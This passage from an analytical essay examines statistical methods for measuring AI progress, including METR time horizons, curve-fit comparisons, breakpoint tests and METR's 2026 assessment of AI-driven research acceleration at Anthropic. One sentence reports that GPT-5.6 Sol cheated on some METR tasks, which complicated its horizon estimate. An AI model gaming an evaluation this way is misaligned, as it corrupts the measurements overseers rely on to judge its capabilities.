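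The choice of tasks can have a similar effect on a single model's score. If METR had used only its private tasks, most models' 50% horizons would have changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's would have fallen from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The note suggests that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

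### Related models are not independent evidence

A standard line fit also assumes that the points deviate from the line independently of one another. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning record-holders, and successive models from one company share training data, methods and priorities. The specialisation Ho and colleagues found in Claude and Gemini models is a sign of this. If the benchmarks favour one company's strengths, they will tend to overrate all its models together.

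Suppose a series contains 12 models, in four families of three released close together, and the errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is only as precise as the average of six independent models, so its standard error is 41% larger than if all 12 were independent. Daily series exaggerate the evidence much more, because they turn a dozen releases into hundreds of points. When Epoch tested which curves fitted best, it allowed for this by removing continuous blocks of 10% of the days instead of single days.

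Resampling whole families is a more general solution. METR does this for its tasks, drawing families of similar tasks first and then tasks within them. For models, this would mean drawing whole companies or model families, but the 13 reasoning record-holders come from only three companies, so the result would be very uncertain.

The ECI and METR's time horizon are not fully independent, because the ECI now includes METR's results as one of its 59 benchmarks. When both show the same change, some of the agreement comes from the data they share.

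## Comparing exponential growth with its rivals

After choosing the models and their scores, an analyst has to decide which curve describes the scores. A claim of exponential growth should pass four tests.

1. Is there a trend larger than the measurement error?
2. Does an exponential fit, with no pattern in the gaps between the points and the curve?
3. Does it beat named rivals? Other curves, such as a logistic curve or a hyperbola, must do worse on the same points when the analyst fits them in the same way.
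4. Does it predict held-out data? A curve can describe the past well and still fail on the next model.

METR's time horizon easily passes the test for a trend. It grew from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, a factor of more than 20,000. That is far larger than the error in a single horizon, which METR says is often a factor of two in either direction. It is much harder to tell whether the time horizon passes the other three tests.

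### What a high R² shows

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* justifies its exponential trend by citing a very good fit, with an R² of at least 0.96. R² is the share of the variation in the points that the fitted line accounts for, so an R² of 1 would mean every point lies on the line. But almost any curve that rises steadily through many doublings gets a high R² on a logarithmic axis.

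The table below shows exponential fits to three artificial, noise-free series. Each fit uses data from years 0 to 6 to predict year 10.

| True curve | R² of the exponential | Prediction for year 10 | True value in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2^t | 1.000 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Faster than exponential, 2^(t + t²/10) | 0.988 | about 46,000 | about 1,050,000 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 0.997 | about 525 | 91 |

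In the faster-than-exponential series, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 5.5 months during the six years of the fit, but no point lies more than half a doubling (a factor of 1.4) from the fitted line. Errors as large as METR's would hide a gap of that size. By year 10, however, the line's forecast is too low by a factor of more than 20.

The pattern of the gaps between the points and the fitted line is more informative than R². If growth is faster than exponential, the first and last points lie above the line and the middle ones below it. If growth is levelling off, the pattern is reversed. With only 12 to 15 noisy points, though, either pattern can appear by chance.

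### How long a logistic curve looks exponential

A logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and midpoint t₀ is K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). Its early part almost coincides with the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

1/(1 + e^(r(t − t₀)))

This ratio shows how far the logistic curve has fallen behind at any date. The last column of the table is calculated for a doubling time of seven months, which makes 1/r about ten months.

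| Time before the midpoint | Logistic curve below the exponential by | Months before the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 3/r | 5% | 30 |
| 2/r | 12% | 20 |
| 1/r | 27% | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |

Ten months before growth in hours starts to slow, the two curves differ by 27%, which is well within the error of a single horizon estimate. Even at the midpoint, when the slowing starts, they differ only by a factor of two. Several models in a row below the old line would be better evidence of a slowdown than one low score, but that evidence takes time to accumulate. An exponential fitted to the same points would also grow slightly more slowly than the old line, which would reduce the visible gap.

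### Comparing curves on equal terms

Besides the straight line and the hyperbola, METR considered curves with more parameters in its 2025 paper, but did not fit them because it had only 12 frontier models. One was the double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. A double exponential can approximate an ordinary exponential as closely as one likes, so it always matches the data it is fitted to at least as well. A slightly better fit would therefore not be evidence that growth is faster than exponential.

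Curves with different formulas also need the same measure of error. In August 2025, a contributor to the forum LessWrong reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's horizons much better than an exponential did. The formula was

H = A/(t₁ − t)^q

where H is the time horizon and t₁ is the date at which it becomes infinite. With q = 2, the hyperbola had a total squared error of 0.21 and the exponential had 1.29.

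Another contributor ran the code and found that it had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves, but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting logarithms keeps percentage errors small but allows large errors in hours for the newest models. When this contributor fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both fits used logarithms. The original poster accepted the correction.

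With q = 1, the hyperbola predicted that time horizons would become infinite in autumn 2025, but METR's best model that November had a horizon of about five hours. The contributor who corrected the fit warned against extrapolating the exponential too. A double exponential looked almost identical on the existing data but predicted much faster growth, while an S-curve with an extra adjustable number fitted slightly better and predicted much slower growth.

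### The case for a logistic curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a slowdown about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was June 6, 2025, so growth in time horizons, measured in hours, would already have been slowing when they wrote. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

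The paper also explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. It treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = base capability × (1 + boost from reasoning)

Base capability covers gains from sources such as larger models and more data. The boost applies only to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Base capability and the reasoning boost each follow their own S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted this formula and estimated that base capability had reached its midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its midpoint in June 2026.

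Staggered S-curves can produce exponential growth. Suppose each new technology raises the horizon tenfold over two years, and the next one starts just as the last one flattens. The horizon then grows tenfold every two years, a doubling time of about seven months. If no new technology arrives, growth stops, and the earlier data would contain no sign of this. Ge and colleagues therefore interpret METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming.

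They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which k S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints multiply together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, α is the gap between midpoints and σ is the logistic function. Well before its midpoint, each factor grows like e^x, and well after it the factor is almost constant. With three factors, the product's growth rate is about 3 before the first midpoint, 2 between the first and second, 1 between the second and third, and 0 after that, so its doubling time gets longer at each midpoint.

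METR's horizons have done the opposite, doubling faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, so the simplified version doesn't match the data. Ge and colleagues' fitted version can match the data because its reasoning boost starts in 2024 and can speed up growth for a while.

The title of a later version, *Position* (2026), replaces the original title's question with a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The argument is more cautious than that title. Both versions say they do not offer a rigorous forecast, and the original calls continued exponential growth plausible.

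### Why an error of 27 against 340 settles little

Squaring errors in minutes gives the newest models almost all the weight. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4, so a 20% error on Codex-Max adds 900 times as much to the total squared error as a 20% error on GPT-4. The logistic curve's advantage thus comes mostly from a few models released in 2025.

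This comparison has the same fault as the first version of the comparison with the hyperbola. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the minutes. Ge and colleagues don't report the error of an exponential fitted to the minutes, but it can't be higher than 340, because fitting to the minutes would give the exponential with the lowest possible error.

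Another result in the same table confirms that the errors are not comparable. Ge and colleagues also tried their two-technology formula with exponentials in place of S-curves, and its error was 2,875. This version becomes METR's exponential when the reasoning boost is close to zero, so its lowest possible error must be about 340 or less. It scored worse because the researchers fitted it to the models' passes and fails on individual tasks, not to the horizons. The S-curve version, fitted the same way, had an error of 204. That is lower than METR's 340, but the formula has six adjustable numbers and METR's has two.

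The logistic curve also fits more closely than the measurements justify. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 to 350 minutes, yet the curve typically passes within about 5 minutes of METR's estimates, so it is probably fitting some of the noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, that their curves have more adjustable parameters, and that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They call for checks against later models, several of which came out in 2026.

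### Checking the forecasts against later models

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. OpenAI released o3 shortly before this curve's midpoint, June 6, 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 shortly after. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, METR (2026) lists 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4. The curve should therefore be at about 100 minutes at its midpoint, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

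In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 289 minutes on the old tasks, which was above that ceiling. The interval around this estimate extended down to 110 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the logistic curve.

The horizons of 2026 models come from Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the estimates for o3 by 29% and for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages gives 4.3 to 5.2 hours. The table uses the figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

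| Model | Release | 50% horizon, in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9 to 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5 to 55.1 |

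The logistic curve with a midpoint in June 2025 has failed, because all five models released after November 2025 have estimates above its ceiling of 5.2 hours. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the whole interval lies above it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to place because it cheated on some tasks. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but even the lowest is more than twice the ceiling.

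METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, has also predicted poorly. According to METR, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after it published the curve, which had predicted growth of 2.4 times. METR's paper also mentioned a trend line through models from 2024 alone, which doubled about every three months and would have predicted eightfold growth.

The seven-month doubling trend also underestimated progress in spring 2026. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 162 minutes, which METR described as on-trend, it reaches about 4.3 hours in April. Adjusting for the new tasks raises this to at most 6.6 hours, still below the interval for Mythos Preview.

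An exponential fitted only to models since 2023 has held up better. In January 2026, METR estimated its doubling time at 131 days. By October, after METR had added the models in the table, the estimate was 129 days, according to Metavert. Some of this stability may be luck, because METR's March correction also lowered recent horizons. The result also supports exponential growth only if the series starts in 2023, and being able to choose the start date makes an exponential easier to fit.

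METR had earlier run a similar check backwards in time. It first measured only models from 2023 onwards, then wrote a set of very short tasks so that it could include GPT-2 and GPT-3. The doubling time was 172 days for the recent models alone and 207 days for the full series, a difference METR regards as within the margin of error. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, growth at the two rates would differ by a factor of less than three, while the horizon itself grew more than a hundredfold.

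The two-technology forecast has not failed in the same way. It is nearly the same as METR's exponential until early July 2026 and flattens only after that, so we can't use the models in the table to tell which is more accurate. Testing the later part of the forecast will require results on the longer tasks that METR added in November.

The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) uses the failed logistic curve to argue more generally that, although every exponential must end eventually, forecasters tend to expect the end too soon. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and official energy forecasts did the same with solar power growth.

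The essay recommends Lindy's law for a process that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. After n years, the chance that it continues for at least s more is n/(n + s). The essay dates the AI trend from 2019, so the chance of at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. If a new trend instead began with reasoning models in September 2024, the chance is only about 53%. The rule gives no way to choose between these start dates, so it is a weak argument for expecting the current pace to last.

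### Four curves that fit METR's task results equally well

Fitting a curve to a dozen horizons throws away information, because each horizon summarises more than a thousand runs. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses the results on individual tasks instead. Its Bayesian model jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model, and constrains ability to follow a chosen curve over time. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so if ability grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially.

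The post compares a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. It scores each by how much probability the fitted model gave to results left out of the fit. On Time Horizon 1.1, the total log-probabilities differed by at most about six points, which the post treats as a tie. The forecasts differ much more. The table shows when, under each curve, the best models would have a 50% chance of success at one-month and 125-year tasks. The post connects the 125-year length with forecasts of fully automated coding.

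| Curve for ability | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
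| With a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The forecasts from the straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by two and a half years for 125-year tasks. Each interval is conditional on its own curve being right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats METR's estimates of human working time as exact.

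The data do rule out some possibilities. The power law can represent growth slower or faster than exponential, and the estimates favoured faster growth. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's figure. The post also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the results contained almost no information about it.

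METR staff replied that models from before 2023 should count against the more sharply bending curves. They guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best from 2019 onwards. When the post's author added the older models, the differences in log-probability shrank to about three points, but a kink appeared around mid-2024 that no smooth curve fit well. The author had considered a line with a bend but did not fit one.

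The test in the post is also an easy one for a forecast, because it leaves out only one result at a time. The curve is usually fitted to other results from the same AI model, and from models released before and after it. METR's March 2026 note leaves out larger blocks of results to compare ways of relating success to task length. For each AI model, it removes whole families of similar tasks, fits the curve to the rest and predicts the missing results. A version with one slope shared by all the AI models predicted best. It beat METR's standard version, which has a separate slope for each model, because the additional slopes had picked up more noise than information.

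Neither test holds back the future. To test a forecast of AI progress, an analyst has to remove every model released after some date.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran such a test on four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the other two with item response theory, one from results on individual questions in mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, and the other from results on WeirdML.

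Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In each curve, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first model in the series.

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new rate for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, with or without a bend | A new rate from a date that the software chooses |
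| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at date t₀ |

The names describe each curve's shape on the scale of y. Epoch had already taken the logarithm of the time horizon, so the single line represents exponential growth of the horizon in hours, and the exponential represents double exponential growth.

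Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting in real time. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the end of the series. The initial cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve had at least four or five points to begin with.

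The main measure was the typical error on models released within six months of each cut-off. Epoch chose this period in advance, so it could not pick one that favoured a particular curve. It also computed errors for the next model alone and for periods of three, nine and twelve months.

Epoch repeated the ranking with some of the data removed to see which curves were nearly as good as the winner. It included a curve in the best-performing set if that curve beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

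The reasoning split did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. For the time horizon, this means two exponentials, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted better than a single exponential since 2023. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any one of these measures, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

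The split benefited from hindsight, even though the predictions used held-out data. No reasoning model existed before September 2024, so a forecaster at the first cut-off for the ECI or the time horizon could not have drawn the second line. Epoch decided to separate the two kinds of model in 2026, when the jump was already visible. The result is good evidence that two lines describe the period better than one, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change, and the method can't predict when another will come.

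Epoch also left out the logistic curve, the main alternative to continued growth, so the study doesn't test the S-curves that Ge and colleagues proposed. Epoch restricted the log-augmented line, the quadratic, the power law and the exponential so that they could only bend upwards. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have represented a slowdown. The study therefore compares steady growth with faster growth.

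The three measures on which the split performed best also overlap, because FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three emphasise programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Automatic checking makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

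On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that this is because recent training has not focused on the test's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the series contains only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go undetected.

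## Testing whether progress has sped up

When Epoch AI drew separate lines for reasoning and other models, it already knew from the record where the change had come. An analyst who asks whether AI has sped up recently usually has no such landmark and must estimate the date of the change along with its size. The usual tool is breakpoint regression, which fits a line with one bend:

score = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ)

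Before the date τ, the last term is zero, so the score rises by b points a year. After it, the score rises by b + d points a year, and the acceleration is (b + d)/b. If the score rose by 15 points a year and then by 30, the acceleration is 2.

To find τ, the software tries each possible date, fits the best line that bends at that date, and keeps the date whose line has the smallest sum of squared errors. Suppose the scores in years 0 to 4 are 100, 115, 130, 160 and 190.

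| Date of the bend | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bend | 22.5 | 22.5 | 1 | 157.5 |
| Year 1 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 2.4 | 67.5 |
| Year 2 | 15 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 19.5 | 34.5 | 1.8 | 67.5 |

Year 2 fits clearly better than the other dates because these scores contain no noise. With real scores, several dates may fit almost equally well, and the ratio depends on which date is chosen.

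The slope after the bend is usually less certain than the slope before it, because the change is recent. If six models are spread evenly over a year and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the standard error of their slope is 2.4 points a year. If the same six models came out within six months, it would be 4.8, enough to move the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one by about 0.3 either way when the earlier rate is 15. Underestimating the earlier rate changes the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount. With a later rate of 30, the ratio is 2 if the earlier rate is 15, but 2.5 if it is 12 and 1.7 if it is 18.

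A single jump in scores can also look like a bend in the trend. Suppose scores rise by 14 points a year, plus one jump of 6 points in the middle of the last year. A straight line fitted to scores spread evenly across that year has a slope of 23 points a year, 1.6 times the earlier rate, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump.

### Why searching for a date causes false alarms

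If progress is perfectly steady, an analyst who tests one date chosen in advance, and counts any change of slope larger than about two standard errors, will get a false alarm 5% of the time. With ten unrelated tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The increase is smaller for ten dates in one series, because neighbouring dates divide the data in nearly the same way, but it is still steep. In a long series, an analyst who searches the middle 70% of the dates and reports the best one will find a change that isn't there about a third of the time. Testing the date where a chart seems to bend also raises the error rate, because the analyst has already searched the dates by eye.

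The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out a correction in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). The analyst calculates a test statistic for every candidate date, keeps the largest, and compares it with what the largest of many statistics would be by chance, rather than with what a single one would be. When only one number can change, such as a slope, the 5% threshold for the statistic rises from 3.84 to nearly 9. The change must therefore be about three standard errors from zero instead of two.

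The test normally doesn't look for a bend in the first or last 15% of the series, because a bend fitted to two or three points is weak evidence. This is a problem for studying AI progress, where the debate is usually about the latest models. In a series from March 2024 to October 2026, the test would not look for a bend in roughly the last five months.

Andrews's thresholds also assume many observations and no time trend. AI series have only a dozen or two models and rise steeply, so a simulation is safer. The analyst generates thousands of series with steady progress and realistic noise, runs the same search for a bend on each, and accepts the bend in the real data only if it is larger than 95% of those found in the simulated series.

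### A trial on simulated data

Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated data before using it on real models. In the simulation, capability rose along a line that suddenly became steeper, while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. They generated benchmark scores from these trends, estimated capability from the scores alone, and searched for a bend in the estimates. The method flagged an acceleration if the ratio of slopes passed a threshold.

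With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all the models had sped up. Noise mattered far more than anything else the researchers varied. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, an eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

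When the researchers simulated steady progress, the method still flagged an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If the pace doubled in 20 periods out of 100 and the method caught all 20, it would also wrongly flag about 30 of the other 80, so most of the accelerations it flagged would be false. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for identifying possible accelerations to study further.

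On real data, the test placed the change in slope in April 2024, with the index rising 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. But the test flagged steady progress as an acceleration so often that it matters little which side of the threshold the result fell on. A better reason to take the result seriously is that METR had found a similar change in time horizons, whose doubling time seemed to fall from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

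The April 2024 date for the speed-up is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster trend, even though the first reasoning model appeared that September. A method that forces two lines to meet can misdate a jump. If capability jumped by 0.15 units in September 2024 and then followed the steeper slope, the two lines would cross about five months earlier, in April.

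### The slope ratio in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has more data on its own models than any outsider, and in 2026 it began to report what that data implied about its pace of progress. It used the AECI, its internal version of the ECI, and published the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models.

The card for Claude Opus 4.7 fitted a line to the eight models that had advanced Anthropic's frontier up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the error of the old trend.

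Anthropic's slope ratio uses only models that advance the frontier, so it excluded Opus 4.7, which scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview. As a result, Opus 4.7 couldn't count as evidence against an acceleration, even though it was on the old trend. That evidence wouldn't be strong, though, since a company may release a model that is weaker than its best.

Anthropic said it had interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview and was confident that those advances came from human research, without significant help from AI. It admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

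In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". To meet that description, the pace must have doubled, the faster pace must last, and AI must be the cause. A ratio of slopes mainly measures the size of the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7. This is compatible with the September statement.

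Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five test tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic described the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion. By then, METR had begun a much deeper investigation.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with key employees. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets, headcounts and staff surveys. They published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

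METR compared the growth of Anthropic's AECI scores before and after October 2025. The scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the old pace was 13.6 points a year, the new one is about 26.

An interval like this covers the noise in the scores, but other reasonable choices in the analysis might give a different ratio. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists further estimates from the assessment, which are included in the table with the others.

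| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range over alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |

The low end of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from no change. If someone chose October 2025 because the scores seemed to bend there, an interval calculated as though the date had been fixed in advance is too narrow.

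The last row is a judgement by METR's staff, based on all the evidence they saw, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. After seeing the evidence, most of the staff on the project now think the pace has roughly doubled, though they still disagree among themselves. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

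### What the unreleased models added

Infobae attributes the difference between Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 to new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express identifies three of them by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the width of the interval. These models are more useful for distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a single jump at Mythos Preview. We can calculate how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model should be in each case from the slope and the 5.8-point lead in the Opus 4.7 card.

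| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump, then the old pace | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025 | 6.1 points | 12.2 points |

In April the two explanations predicted almost the same score. A year of evenly spread scores with one jump of that size would also give a fitted ratio of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 in the Haiku card. By October the predictions were more than 6 points apart. Zvi thinks a single jump is a defensible reading of the public models, but not once the internal models are added to the chart.

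How the models are dated could still distort the comparison. Suppose the older models are dated by their release and the newest by the end of their training. A model that Anthropic finished in October 2026 and released three months later would then be dated three months too early relative to the older ones. Progress that seemed to take 12 months would really have taken 15, and correcting for this would reduce a ratio of 1.9 to 1.5. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid the problem.

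### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is less than the doubling due to AI that Anthropic looks for in its system cards. If the pace is instead 3 times the old one, the same calculation gives 2.6, which is above that threshold.

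The 80% has to come from other evidence, because a ratio of slopes doesn't show what caused it. Some of that evidence comes from informal polls of Anthropic's employees. Users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

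A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or just under half. Most of the remaining time then goes to work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

The timing counts against the view that AI caused the whole change, because the faster trend starts in October 2025, when the available models were much weaker than later ones. Anthropic also credited people with the advances behind Mythos Preview. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and thinks AI's contribution has grown since. The case for AI as the main cause therefore depends most on the last few months, which contain the fewest models.

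Outsiders can do little to check it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

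Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The reason given for them is that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it leaves the estimate of AI's share without public evidence.

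METR and Anthropic also seem to have interpreted the summer's evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration. After reading the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

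### Other explanations

Growth can seem to have sped up a lot because the earlier period was unusually slow. METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration for this reason, and lists possible causes of Anthropic's slow growth from 2023 to 2025. If normal growth would have been 18 points a year, instead of 13.6, then the present pace of about 26 is only 1.4 times normal. OpenAI also seems to have had a slow period. Zvi points out that its perplexity figures had barely changed since GPT-4, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A recovery from a slow period would be a real acceleration compared with 2024, but not necessarily faster growth than the long-term trend.

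Part of Anthropic's faster pace may also come from catching up with its rivals, which it had done by June 2026. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers, well below Anthropic's 1.9, fits this explanation. METR also suggests that earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or that these models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. But catching up cannot easily explain progress after Anthropic took the lead, which includes the unreleased models from July to October.

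An industry can appear to accelerate even when no company in it does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in the revenue of the leading AI companies. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing at a rate equivalent to eightfold a year. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

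Combined growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The capability frontier also speeds up, but abruptly, on the day a faster-improving company overtakes the leader. This effect could account for some of the 1.4, but not for the 1.9, which compares Anthropic with itself.

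Rising revenue also pays for more computing power, and Todd treats this as part of a cycle in which better models earn more money. But steady growth in spending is not enough to steepen an index, because in the formula Ho and colleagues use, multiplying training compute by the same factor every year adds the same number of capability units every year. To multiply the total pace by 1.9 with no change in methods, compute would have to grow more than 80-fold a year instead of about 4.5-fold.

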